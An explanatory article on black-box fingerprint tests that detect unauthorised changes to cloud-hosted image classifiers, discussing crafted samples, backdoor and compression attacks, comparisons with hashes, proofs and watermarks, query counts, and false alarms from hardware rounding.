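# Black-box fingerprint tests for detecting modified image classifiers

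## How a remote classifier is tested for changes

A black-box fingerprint test lets the owner of an image classifier check whether the copy running on someone else's computers is still the model the owner handed over. The owner sends a few specially crafted images to the copy and compares its labels with the original model's. A different label means the copy has changed. Researchers have worked on such tests since 2018, mostly looking for better images to send.

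The usual setting is commercial cloud hosting. An organisation (the owner) trains or downloads a classifier and uploads it to a platform (the provider) such as Amazon SageMaker or Microsoft Azure ML. The provider stores and runs the model and opens a query interface (an API) through which customers send images and receive answers, typically at a price per query. After the upload, the owner has only black-box access to the deployed model, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's files or weights. The same problem can arise outside the cloud, and *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) also considers models that a manufacturer builds into devices and then ships.

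*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers an owner who checks a remote model by retrieving the file or its hash (a short checksum that changes when the file does). The provider controls what the owner receives, so a dishonest provider can keep the original on disk, hand it over on request, and serve customers from a different model. Even an honest provider may not check its storage often, so the owner could learn of damage long after it began. A query reaches the system that answers customers, as long as the provider cannot tell a test from ordinary traffic. *VerIDeep* focuses on changes to the numbers inside the model. It does not address whether the provider's machines execute the program faithfully, since protected hardware such as Intel's SGX already addresses that problem.

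### From image to label

Those numbers are the weights. An image enters the classifier as a list of pixel intensities and passes through layers that multiply it by weights and apply simple nonlinear steps. The final layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The class with the highest probability is the top-1 label, and the interface often returns only this label. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known labels of many example images as closely as possible.

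A traffic-sign classifier with three classes might give a photograph logits of 3.0 for "stop", 2.8 for "yield" and 0.5 for "speed limit". Softmax turns these into 53%, 43% and 4%, so the classifier answers "stop". If someone alters the weights slightly and the "yield" logit rises to 3.1, "yield" leads by 51% to 46% and the label changes. If the logits had started at 8, 2 and 1, the same increase would not have changed the label. A good classifier separates the top two logits this widely for most photographs, so an owner who wants to notice small changes has to look for photographs where they are close.

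The gradient measures how fast an output changes as one of the numbers it depends on changes. If raising a certain weight by 0.01 raises the "yield" logit by 0.05, the gradient of that logit with respect to that weight is 5, and raising the weight by 0.04 would bring "yield" level with "stop" (assuming the other logits don't change). Gradients with respect to pixels likewise show how to alter an image to move its logits in a chosen direction.

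The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest logit. The first photograph lies close to it, with its top two logits only 0.2 apart, and the second lies far away. Changing the weights moves the boundary, and an image that the boundary crosses gets a new label.

An adversarial example is an ordinary image with a small, deliberate change that makes the classifier answer wrongly, while the classifier's decision boundary stays fixed. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) gives the standard definition as the altered image x̂ closest to the original x for which f(x̂) ≠ y, where f is the classifier and y the correct label. Test images for detecting changes are made with many of the same techniques but serve a different purpose. He and colleagues describe the difference using θ for the weights. An adversarial example satisfies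 f_θ(x + Δx) ≠ f_θ(x), so the input changes and the model does not. The owner instead wants an image z with f_θ(z) ≠ f_θ+Δθ(z), which means the original and modified weights give different answers for the same image, whether or not the original answer was correct.

### The test, step by step

Usually before uploading the model, the owner uses full access to its weights and gradients to craft fingerprint samples, which are inputs whose outputs are likely to change if the model is modified. Some papers call these markers or sensitive samples. Most methods make only small changes to an ordinary image from the classifier's normal data, because a provider who could spot the test images might use a saved copy of the original model to answer them.

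Next the owner runs each sample through the original classifier and stores the output with the sample. The resulting list of pairs, {(v₁, f_θ(v₁)), …, (vₙ, f_θ(vₙ))}, is the fingerprint. The owner keeps it secret.

Once the model is live, the owner submits the same images through the interface that customers use and compares the returned labels with the stored ones. Le Merrer and Trédan, and Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) in *PublicCheck*, treat a single differing label as enough to conclude that the deployed model is not the original. If the traffic-sign photograph was stored as "stop" and comes back as "yield", the owner concludes that the model has changed. This rule requires a deterministic classifier, in which the same weights and the same image always produce the same label. The number of images the owner should send depends on how likely each one's label is to change when the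 model is modified.

A model that passes the test once may still be modified later, since an attacker can strike at any time after deployment. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore frame the task as checking that a model stays stable over a period, and they expect the owner to repeat the challenge often. Frequent repetition and the price per query are both reasons to keep the list of queries short. Wang and colleagues also allow testing by brokers who resell access to a model and by clients who pay for it, and they let a trusted third party supply the test images.

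How well a test detects changes depends heavily on what the classifier returns. Some interfaces return a probability for every class, some the few highest-ranked labels, and some only the top-1 label. Probabilities can reveal a change that doesn't alter the label, such as a shift from 53% to 50%. In *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), He, Zhang and Lee measured the effect on a face-recognition model in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. With a single fingerprint sample and only the top-1 label, the test missed the change in 5.93% of trials. With the top three labels, or with all probabilities to two decimal places, the miss rate was 0.00%. Later detectors nevertheless assume that only the top-1 label is available. Le Merrer and Trédan explain that attackers can use published probabilities to steal a model, so a careful operator withholds them.

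### What can change, and who would change it

A modification is any change to the deployed model's weights or structure that the owner did not authorise. He and colleagues name three parties who could make one. A network attacker can alter the model on its way to the cloud, and someone who exploits a weakness in cloud storage can swap the stored file. The cloud provider can change the model without an exploit because it has full read and write access. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, add that a commercial rival may tamper with a competitor's model to make it perform badly.

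A backdoor, called a trojan in older papers, makes the model misclassify inputs that carry a particular trigger while it behaves normally on others. The attacker, who usually plans to submit inputs with the trigger later, adds it to a share of the training images, gives those images the desired wrong label and retrains the model. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) stamped a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard on 10% of the training images. They aimed for a trigger that worked 90% of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy by no more than three percentage points.

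In this literature, data poisoning means retraining the model on malicious examples so that it gets a chosen class wrong, with no trigger needed. He and colleagues use a traffic-sign model that was 95.6% accurate before the attack. One poisoned version misread 98.6% of stop signs, and another read 87.3% of them as 100 km/h speed limit signs. The attacker may want to cause accidents or to make the owner's product look dangerous. Spoiling every class would be easier, but the owner would notice that with a few ordinary images, so the tests focus on attacks that leave the other classes alone.

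Both rely on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, commonly on a small new dataset. Le Merrer and Trédan also count it as an attack when an operator, without malice, adapts a model to new data without the creator's approval. Their fine-tuning used only 300 images of handwritten digits and cut the accuracy of one small network from 98.49% to 97.54%. Hoque and colleagues made even smaller changes, retraining only the last layer and stopping as soon as one monitored prediction changed.

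A provider can save money by pruning or quantizing a model while the customer still pays for the full one. Pruning removes the weights that matter least, typically by setting the smallest ones to zero; Hoque and colleagues removed between 5% and 40%. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, such as an 8-bit integer in place of a 32-bit number, which cuts storage to a quarter. A combination of such methods cited by He and colleagues shrank VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, by a factor of 49 with a 0.33% loss of accuracy. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, so its size fell from some 550 megabytes to about 11. Measuring accuracy may not reveal these changes, since accuracy can even rise, as it did from 98.49% to 98.51% when Le Merrer and Trédan quantized their small digit network.

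A bit flip changes a stored weight directly, with no retraining. In the common 8-bit format, the number 5 is 00000101, and flipping the first bit turns it into −123. An attacker who can reach the memory or storage that holds the weights may therefore need very few flips. Hoque and colleagues limited themselves to five. They used gradients to choose the bits and, to mimic an attacker avoiding notice, preferred flips that changed the fewest predictions on a sample of inputs.

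### The glasses, and what an accuracy check misses

The case for crafted images relies largely on one example from He and colleagues, in which someone has modified a face-recognition system to identify anyone wearing a specific pair of glasses as "A. J. Buckley". The model still recognises people correctly when they aren't wearing the glasses. If the system controls entry to a building that Buckley is allowed into, anyone with the glasses can get in too. In their experiment on VGG-Face, a face-recognition network that was 74.8% accurate before the modification, the glasses triggered the false identification every time.

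Measuring a deployed model's accuracy on a batch of labelled photographs can miss a backdoor triggered by a particular pair of glasses. Nobody in the owner's photographs wears those glasses, and the owner does not know to try them. The test therefore covers only images on which the attacker tried to preserve the model's behaviour. Le Merrer and Trédan examined a publicly available VGG-Face model with this kind of backdoor. The model's makers had reported a loss of only 2.35% on the original test data. An accuracy estimate from 200 photographs varies by about three percentage points by chance, so a loss of that size would not stand out.

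Comparing labels one by one is more sensitive than comparing accuracy, even with ordinary photographs. If a model's answer for a face changes from one wrong name to another, its accuracy stays the same, but the label comparison detects the change. In tests by He and colleagues, reducing the chance of missing a backdoored face model to one in a thousand took 28 ordinary images or two crafted ones. The glasses example therefore shows a weakness of accuracy figures more than of ordinary images, though needing a fourteenth as many queries matters to someone who pays for each one and repeats the test.

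Retraining the weights to recognise the glasses that trigger a backdoor also shifts the decision boundary in places the attacker didn't consider. A fingerprint test detects these side effects rather than the glasses themselves. If a backdoor changed the answer only when the trigger was present, neither kind of image would reveal it, unless one happened to resemble the trigger.

### Detectors from 2018 to 2025

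The detectors differ mainly in where they look for images that react to such side effects.

- 2018: *VerIDeep*, by He and colleagues, searches for images whose outputs respond strongly to changes in the weights; the 2019 conference version is the method that later papers call SSF.
- 2019: *TamperNN*, by Le Merrer and Trédan, tries several recipes, among them pushing images just across a decision boundary.
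- 2021: AID, by Aramoon, Chen and Qu, evens out the logits of different classes, in Bai and colleagues' description.
- 2021 and 2022: Docena and colleagues, then Kuttichira and colleagues, keep SSF's goal but search with constraint solvers and Bayesian optimization respectively, again by Bai and colleagues' account.
- 2022: *PublicCheck*, by Wang and colleagues, uses an image-generating model to find samples near a boundary without reading the classifier's weights.
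- 2023: DBFW, by Yin and colleagues, evens out the probabilities where AID evens out the logits.
- 2024: *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) places pairs of samples on either side of a boundary, so that movement in either direction flips a label.
- 2024: IBSF, by Bai and colleagues, looks for points where several classes tie.
- 2024: MiSentry, as Hoque and colleagues describe it, crafts images on which the original disagrees with a collection of deliberately modified copies.
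- 2025: Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, place samples near steep boundaries, where outputs change fastest.

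## Integrity fingerprints compared with hashes, ownership fingerprints and watermarks

The detectors listed above produce integrity fingerprints, which an owner uses to check whether a model is exactly the one they deployed. The model's accuracy and origin don't matter. If an operator modified the owner's classifier without permission, it should fail the test even if the change raised its accuracy by a percentage point.

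File hashes, cryptographic proofs, ownership fingerprints and watermarks support different verdicts, although they can all look like alternatives to an integrity fingerprint test. Papers in this field don't use the names consistently.

### Hashes and proofs of computation

A hash reveals even the smallest change to a file, but *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) describes two problems with using one to check a model. The party checking the model may be unable to compute the hash, and editing a comment in the file would change the hash even though the model works exactly as before.

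A proof of correct computation covers the answers a server returns, so the client doesn't need the server's copy of the file. In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) built what they believe was the first such system for neural networks. The client sends a batch of inputs, and the server returns the network's outputs and then responds to a series of random challenges. Both sides know the weights, so the client could run the network itself, but checking the proof was 8 to 80 times faster.

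The challenges use the sum-check protocol. Suppose the server claims that g(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + 1 sums to 12 over the four ways of setting x₁ and x₂ to 0 or 1. It first sends the partial sum over x₂, which is h(x₁) = 8x₁ + 2. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = 12, picks a random number, say 5, and computes h(5) = 42. The server now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 42, and a second round removes x₂ in the same way. Finally, the client evaluates g once, at the random point chosen over the two rounds, and checks the result against the server's last claim. If the server had claimed 13, it would have had to send a false line such as 9x₁ + 2. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random choice almost always leaves the server with another false claim, and if the last claim is false, the client's final check fails.

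Ghodsi and colleagues write the arithmetic of each layer as a sum of this kind and work backwards from the outputs to the inputs. They calculate modulo a very large prime, which keeps the chance of accepting a false result below one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. The server did less than 5% extra work.

A SafetyNets proof is firmer evidence than a fingerprint because it establishes that every answer in the batch is the one the agreed network produces. A fingerprint test directly checks only the owner's chosen images. But the server has to run the SafetyNets protocol, and the network has to be compatible with it. SafetyNets allows layers that square their inputs and layers that add up neighbouring values, but not ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) or max pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values), both common in image classifiers. Its experiments used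 networks of three and four layers.

Later systems can handle larger image classifiers. *Auditing MLaaS Inference Service Quality without Ground Truth via Mutual Information* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider show that a model computed an answer without revealing its weights. One system, zkCNN, takes 88.3 seconds to generate a proof for VGG-16 and 59.3 milliseconds to verify it. Such schemes often need a separate proof for each answer, and at that speed proving a thousand answers would take about a day. A 2024 system, psvCNN, generates proofs 3,765 times faster than the earlier vCNN. Zhu and colleagues still consider the approach impractical for models that need a lot of computation. They propose that a trusted auditor inspect the outputs of the model's intermediate layers instead, which takes less computation but still requires the provider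 to hand over those outputs.

*VeriDL* (Dong, Zhang and Wang, 2021) verifies an earlier stage, the training. A client sends its data and an untrained network to a provider, who returns the trained weights with a proof. The proof includes the model's error when training supposedly finished and its error after one more round. A third party confirms, without seeing the client's data, that both errors come from it, and accepts the model if they differ by no more than a small constant. When Dong and colleagues replaced the outputs of 1% of the neurons with random values, the check caught every resulting false report.

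A VeriDL proof examines only the last two rounds of training. It shows that training on the right data had levelled off, and it would accept any weights for which that is true. It does not show which model the provider serves later. The published version covers only fully connected networks, not the convolutional networks used for most image classification.

### Ownership fingerprints

An ownership fingerprint helps an owner check whether someone else's classifier is a stolen copy. It has to survive modification, because a thief may have compressed or retrained the copy before offering it. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) sends n crafted images to the suspect classifier and counts the m images to which the suspect and the owner's model give the same label. If the matching rate m/n reaches a chosen threshold, the owner concludes that the suspect is probably pirated and looks for further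 evidence. *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* (Yin, Yin and Zhang, 2022) computes the same fraction to test integrity, and concludes that the model has changed if the fraction is below 1.0.

Both tests use images near the decision boundary, where even classifiers with similar accuracy tend to disagree. Cao and colleagues avoid images on the boundary itself, because a slight modification changes their labels. They also avoid images far from it, because independently trained classifiers label those the same way. To find images in between, they pick two classes *i* and *j*, take an image that the classifier labels *i*, and adjust it to minimise

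ReLU(Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + ReLU(max Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x)),

where Z stands for the logits and the maximum runs over all classes *t* other than *i* and *j*. The first term reaches zero once *j* leads *i* by at least k. The second reaches zero once no other class scores higher than *i*. With k = 0 the search could stop at an exact tie. With k = 5, class *j* ends up at least 148 times as probable as class *i*, and the boundary can move some way before the label changes.

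Raising k makes the labels survive heavier modification, but it also makes an unrelated classifier more likely to produce the same labels. Finding 100 suitable images took 37.8 seconds for a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. A well-known method for making adversarial examples took more than five hours to find images that worked about equally well, because it is also designed to keep the changes to each image small.

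Sample Correlation fingerprinting, or SAC, moves further from individual labels. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, argue that a thief can defeat fingerprints made from adversarial examples by training the copy to resist such examples. Adapting the copy to a new task can also remove the very classes the fingerprint relies on. They therefore compare pairs of images. If the original model gives two images similar outputs, a stolen copy probably does too, even if both outputs have shifted. For n images they compute the similarity of every pair of outputs and arrange the results in an n-by-n matrix C. The owner treats a suspect as stolen if

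‖C_suspect − C_original‖₁ / n² ≤ d,

which means that the average difference between corresponding entries is at most a threshold d.

Guan and colleagues use photographs that the original model misclassifies, or images made by pasting patches of one photograph into another, because nearly all classifiers agree on easy photographs. They report that SAC separated stolen from unrelated models perfectly in most tests, which covered fine-tuning, pruning, transfer to new tasks and training a new model on the original's answers. An integrity test, by contrast, should flag a model if even one output has changed.

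### A stolen copy after fine-tuning

If a thief copies a classifier, retrains its last layer and offers it as a new service, the copy should pass the ownership test because it derives from the owner's model, and fail the integrity test because it has been modified. The table applies both rules to the same 100 IPGuard images, using Cao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results and an illustrative ownership threshold of 50 matches.

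| Suspect model | Matching labels out of 100 | Ownership rule (at least 50) | Integrity rule (all 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer fine-tuned | 100 | Stolen | No change found |
| All layers fine-tuned | 100 | Stolen | No change found |
| 4/16 of filters pruned, then retrained | 99 | Stolen | Not the original |
| 7/16 of filters pruned, then retrained | 71 | Stolen | Not the original |
| Same architecture, trained separately | 0 to 9 | Not stolen | Not the original |

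The ownership verdicts are all correct, and any threshold from 10 to 71 would have given the same verdicts. The integrity rule misses both fine-tuned copies because IPGuard's images lie too far from the decision boundary for fine-tuning to change their predicted labels. Requiring a perfect score therefore doesn't turn an ownership fingerprint into an integrity test.

Yin and colleagues made a similar modification and tested it with images built to be fragile. They also used 100 images and a CIFAR-10 ResNet classifier, and fine-tuned only the last layer. Over 60 rounds of fine-tuning, an average of 43% of the labels still matched, and the drop began in the first round. The gap between 43% and 100% is large, but this isn't a controlled comparison because the two experiments differ in network size and fine-tuning data.

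The gap depends on how the images are generated. Yin and colleagues train an image generator with a setting, *a*, that controls how strongly it favours images for which several classes have nearly equal probabilities. Fine-tuning the classifier changed none of the labels at *a* = 1, but at *a* = 800 only 26% on average still matched the original labels.

The owner would learn from these fragile images that the thief's service isn't running the original model. That wouldn't support an accusation of theft, since an unrelated classifier would fail the same test. An owner worried about both tampering and theft needs a separate set of images for each.

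### Fragile watermarks

Cao and colleagues distinguish watermarks, which the owner embeds by interfering with the model's training or fine-tuning, from fingerprints, which the owner extracts from a finished model. Most watermarks serve to prove ownership and should survive changes to the model. A fragile watermark should break when the model changes, so it serves as an integrity check.

Embedding a watermark in a classifier can reduce its accuracy. In 2021 Renjie Zhu and co-authors proposed retraining a classifier to give chosen labels to a set of trigger images. Later fine-tuning disturbs those labels. When Yin and colleagues applied this method to a CIFAR-10 classifier, its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.3%, so it made about a tenth more errors. Ownership watermarks can also reduce accuracy. Cao and colleagues cite a loss of 0.5% from embedding only 20 images in a classifier for ImageNet,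 a much larger image collection, and Guan and colleagues cite one method that lost 4% on CIFAR-10. The owner must also be able to retrain the model, which isn't possible for some older models, and should test it again afterwards.

Some watermarking schemes write check information into the weights. *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses this information to find and restore altered weights, and reports good recovery when an attacker had modified fewer than 20% of the weights. Embedding the watermark significantly reduced some models' accuracy, and an additional step recovered more than 15% of that loss. A black-box test can't locate or repair altered weights, but reading the watermark requires access to the weights.

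Embedding a watermark is hard to justify for an owner who can only send queries. Yin and colleagues' images detected fine-tuning without any change to the original classifier, so its accuracy stayed at 91.2%. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024), which applies fragile watermarks to networks that output images, lists fidelity (keeping the model's original performance) as one of three requirements for a successful watermark.

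A semi-fragile watermark tolerates some modifications. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes a 2024 method by Yuan and co-authors that accepts light changes such as pruning and raises an alarm only for attacks such as backdoors. This suits an operator who routinely compresses models, but not a customer who wants to know whether the provider has pruned the model. According to the survey, the settings that separate harmless from harmful changes are hard to choose.

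Many papers call a method a watermark even when it doesn't change the model. Yin and colleagues do so in their title, as does *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) argues that fingerprinting is a kind of fragile watermarking because fingerprint samples work as triggers. The survey uses "fragile model watermark" for both, but suggests saying that an owner "generates" a watermark when the method only finds input-output pairs that the model already has. "Fingerprint" is also ambiguous by itself, since He and colleagues use it for a test that any modified model should fail, and Cao and colleagues use it for one that a modified copy should pass.

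## How many queries a test needs and what its result proves

An integrity test fails a model for a single changed label because of how Le Merrer and Trédan define a difference between models. They treat a classifier M as a function that takes an image x from the set X of all possible inputs and returns a label M(x). Two models M and M′ are distinguishable if M(x) ≠ M′(x) for at least one x in X. Nobody can try every image, so they add a weaker notion, under which two models are α-set indistinguishable if they return the same label for every image in a chosen set α.

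A single disagreement proves that the model was modified under the first definition. Agreement on a hundred images shows only that the models match on those images. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and for any list of test images, some classifiers match the original on every image in the list and answer wrongly on all others. A provider who knew the list could build such a classifier by storing the original's answers.

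Two classifiers can give the same label to every image in X and still have different weights. For example, doubling every weight and bias in the final layer doubles every logit, so the highest logit stays the highest and no label changes.

Small modifications can come close to this. Le Merrer and Trédan set all weights below 0.003 to zero in a small digit classifier and found no image among 10,000 test digits that revealed the change. For this case, they report an unchanged accuracy of 98.49%, which is slightly weaker evidence than identical labels would be.

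### From flip rate to number of queries

The flip rate p is the share of a set of images whose labels differ between the original and the modified model. A sample drawn at random from the set reveals the modification with probability p and misses it with probability 1 − p. If the samples miss independently of each other, all s of them miss with probability (1 − p)ˢ. The detection probability is therefore

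c = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ.

To find the number of queries for a chosen c, the owner needs (1 − p)ˢ ≤ 1 − c. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

s ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

For 99% detection and p = 0.5, the right-hand side is 6.64, so the owner needs 7 queries. For p = 0.01 it is 458.2, so the owner needs 459. Le Merrer and Trédan round down to 6 and 458, which fall just short of the target (six queries give 98.4%). When p is small, the number of queries is close to 4.6/p, so a crafting method that doubles the flip rate halves the number needed.

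The owner can use the same formula to work out how much a passed test proves. After s matching labels, the owner can rule out, with 99% confidence, any modification with a flip rate above 1 − 0.01^(1/s). This limit is 48% after seven matches, 4.5% after 100, and 1% after 459.

### Where the independence premise fails

Le Merrer and Trédan state that they assume independence, which can be checked against measurements by He and colleagues. To detect one compressed classifier, He and colleagues needed 126 ordinary images for a miss rate of 1%, 189 for 0.1% and 252 for 0.01%. Each tenfold reduction took 63 more images, which matches the formula for a flip rate of about 3.6%. With crafted samples picked at random, they needed 20, 29 and 40, which fits a flip rate of about 21%. The good fit is unsurprising because they repeatedly drew samples at random against the same modified model, which makes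 the draws close to independent.

An owner can get a lower miss rate than independent samples would give by choosing samples that complement each other. A weight attached to an inactive neuron (one whose output is zero for a given image) has no effect on the result, so that image can't reveal changes to the weight. He and colleagues therefore select samples that together activate as many neurons as possible. One such sample missed the compressed model in 48.93% of trials. Two would miss it in 23.9% of trials if their misses were independent, but the measured rate was 15.56%. It isn't clear how far this advantage extends, because the reported results conflict. In one place they give a miss rate of 0.04% with 8 selected samples, and in another they say 18 are needed to reach 0.1%. Samples can also overlap, in which case they add less information, and ten near-copies of one image would reveal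 little more than the first.

More seriously, the owner doesn't know which modification to expect, and so doesn't know p. Suppose that half of all modified models have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0. The average is 0.1, for which the formula gives 44 queries. Those queries will detect almost every model in the first half and none in the second, so the true detection probability is about 50%, and more queries from the same set won't raise it above that.

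When flip rates vary between modifications, using their average understates the chance of a miss. The miss probability (1 − p)ˢ is a convex function of p for s above 1, so it falls steeply at first and then flattens out as p rises. The average of the miss probabilities is therefore at least as high as the miss probability at the average p. To get a dependable figure, an owner should plan for the lowest flip rate worth catching (21 queries for p = 0.2) and accept that the set will miss some modifications altogether. The miss rates from He and colleagues don't solve this problem, because they are averages over draws of samples against particular attacked models, not over the modifications an owner might face.

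A deterministic model gives the same labels to the same images, so repeating a test with those images won't detect a modification that the first round missed. If an owner sends the same seven images every week for a year, the later rounds add no evidence about a modification made before the first week. They can catch later changes, but catching the earlier one takes new samples.

### The claim of zero false alarms

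A false alarm occurs when the test flags an unmodified model as modified. Le Merrer and Trédan argue that this cannot happen if the original model is deterministic, because the owner already knows the right label for every sample. For the same reason, He et al. call zero false alarms "guaranteed", and they saw none in their experiments, run on a single server with one graphics processor (GPU).

The guarantee depends on three premises:

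- the same weights and the same pixels always produce the same label, on the owner's machine and on the provider's;
- the provider's system feeds the classifier exactly the pixels that the owner used;
- nobody has updated the model with the owner's permission since the owner stored the labels.

The first premise requires more than determinism as usually understood. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, call inference deterministic if one platform always gives the same output for the same input, and consistent if all platforms give the same output for that input. An owner who stores labels at home and compares them with labels from a cloud server needs consistency. Formal verification of neural networks has a similar gap. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that a verifier can correctly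 bound a network's exact outputs and still fail to bound the outputs on a particular machine.

### Why machines disagree about the same model

Computers store fractions with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the total. Schlögl and colleagues illustrate this with numbers that keep only one significant digit. Adding 7 and 4 gives 11, which rounds to 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. Subtracting 5 from 4 first gives −1, and then adding 7 gives 6. A classifier adds millions of products, and each processor groups them in whatever way is fastest.

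Schlögl and colleagues ran the same image classifiers on the same inputs on 75 hardware configurations and found up to 26 different sets of output probabilities. On CPUs, the differences came mainly from how many numbers the chip processes at once and how many cores share the work. Each CPU gave the same results on every run, but 39 of 99 GPU outputs varied between runs. TensorFlow, the software they used, times several algorithms for each convolution layer at the start of a session and keeps the fastest, and which one is fastest can depend on how busy the machine is. One Nvidia P100 produced four different outputs in 33 sessions. An honest provider could cause the same variation by restarting a server.

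Other hardware and software also introduce variation. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), an operation that reverses a pooling step gave three different results over 10,000 identical runs on AMD hardware, though it was repeatable on Nvidia hardware. That operation is rare in classifiers. Batching, in which a server processes several customers' images together, matters more for fingerprint tests. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (2025), Möller, Pirch and colleagues warn that the size and order of a batch can alter the results even with the same mathematical library. They avoided the problem by processing one image at a time, so they don't report how often it occurs.

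These differences are tiny and usually don't change the label. In an example by Schlögl and colleagues, a picture of a shirt was labelled "shirt" on all three processors tested, with a probability of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. An owner who compared the probabilities to eight decimal places would have raised a false alarm. Comparing only the labels, or the probabilities to two decimal places, would have avoided it.

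### Samples close to a tie

The same three processors disagreed about a second picture, adjusted to lie almost exactly between two classes. The Intel processors returned "shirt" with a probability of 0.50000011, and the AMD processor returned "coat" with 0.49999996. Fingerprint samples often lie near a decision boundary, so the images that react best to small modifications of the classifier are also the most sensitive to rounding. Shanmugavelu et al. (2025) likewise found that the order of additions on a GPU could cause misclassification of an unchanged input, particularly near the boundary, although they studied linear classifiers and networks for graph data.

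How much this matters depends on how close the samples are to the decision boundary. In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) searched for images whose predicted label identifies the processor that ran the model, an idea they had introduced in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021). They moved each image towards the boundary until the top two probabilities differed by less than about one in a million, then refined it using outputs from the other processors. Starting from 400 images per dataset, they succeeded for 70.5% of clothing pictures and 28.25% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Their search resembles the ones that produce fingerprint samples but continues for much longer. The traffic-sign photograph with logits of 3.0 and 2.8 is close enough to the boundary to react to a small change in the weights, but rounding errors are too small to close the gap of 0.2.

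Möller and colleagues give the most useful figures for an owner because they compared a targeted search with simpler ways of approaching the boundary. They kept every image in the standard 8-bit format, which limits pixels to 256 brightness levels.

| Method, CIFAR-10 images | Two CPU libraries disagree | CPU and GPU disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Search for images on which the libraries disagree | 13.61% | 95.26% |
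| *iNNformant* search | 1.41% | 67.38% |
| Repeated halving between two images of different classes | under 0.1% | 18.14% |
| Adversarial examples with the smallest possible change | 0% | 1.76% |

The last two rows are closer to what an owner would do, since an owner has no reason to look for disagreements between machines. They suggest that comparing results from two CPUs is fairly safe from false alarms, but that comparing a CPU with a GPU may not be. If rounding differences flip each sample's result with probability q when the model is unmodified, the chance of a false alarm from s samples follows the same formula as detection, 1 − (1 − q)ˢ. For seven samples, it is about 12% with q = 1.76% and 75% with q = 18.14%, assuming that the flips are independent and that the owner's samples are as likely to flip as these images.

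Möller and colleagues also estimated how large the regions are in which two libraries disagree. Regions between CPU libraries rarely extended beyond 100 steps between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, which is about six millionths for a pixel value between 0.5 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Regions between a CPU and a GPU could reach 100,000 steps, or roughly one and a half brightness levels. An owner can therefore avoid most of these disagreements by stopping the search a little short of the tie, running the candidates on several kinds of hardware and discarding any whose label varies. This makes the test somewhat less sensitive to the smallest modifications.

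Changing the numerical precision can also reduce disagreements. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjusted radiology images until a ResNet-18 classifier answered correctly on one GPU and wrongly when several GPUs shared the work. They succeeded for 21% to 27% of images. When they ran the few layers that amplified the differences at higher precision, the success rate on two GPUs fell to zero. The provider would have to make this change. Lowering the precision is less dependable. In one of Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme's comparisons, converting a classifier from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers cut the number of distinct outputs from nine to three, but there seemed to be no pattern in which processors then agreed. The conversion also alters the weights, so the owner would have to fingerprint the converted model.

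### Preprocessing and authorised changes

Many services resize, crop or recompress an uploaded image before the classifier receives it. These steps can change pixel values by one or more brightness levels. One level is 1/255 of the range, or about 0.004, which is tens of thousands of times larger than a rounding error of one ten-millionth. A sample that still works on a different processor could easily fail after JPEG compression. Every machine in the hardware studies received identical pixels, so the studies don't show how often this would happen.

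The owner can reduce the risk by submitting images at the exact size the classifier expects, in a lossless format such as PNG, and by running the provider's preprocessing code when storing the labels. Alternatively, the owner can record the labels through the live interface straight after deployment, so that they reflect the provider's preprocessing and hardware. But this treats whatever model is running at that moment as the original, so a model swapped in before the first query would pass every later test.

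Authorised updates also change the model, so a test that reports a change after one is correct. Whether fine-tuning or quantization counts as an attack depends on who approved it, and the owner can't tell that from a label. After each approved update, the owner should store new labels and preferably craft new samples too, since an image close to the old boundary may be far from the new one. If a provider updates a model without telling the owner, the test will cause alarms that correctly indicate a change but misleadingly suggest an attack.

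### What it costs to tolerate a few disagreements

An owner who can't rule out occasional innocent flips could raise the alarm only when more than t labels differ. The chance of missing a modification is then the chance of t or fewer disagreements among s samples, which, with independent samples, is

Σ C(s, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ˢ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to t,

where C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of s. With t = 0 only the term (1 − p)ˢ remains. The table shows how many queries keep the miss probability at or below 1%.

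| Flip rate p | No disagreement tolerated | One tolerated | Two tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 64 | 81 |
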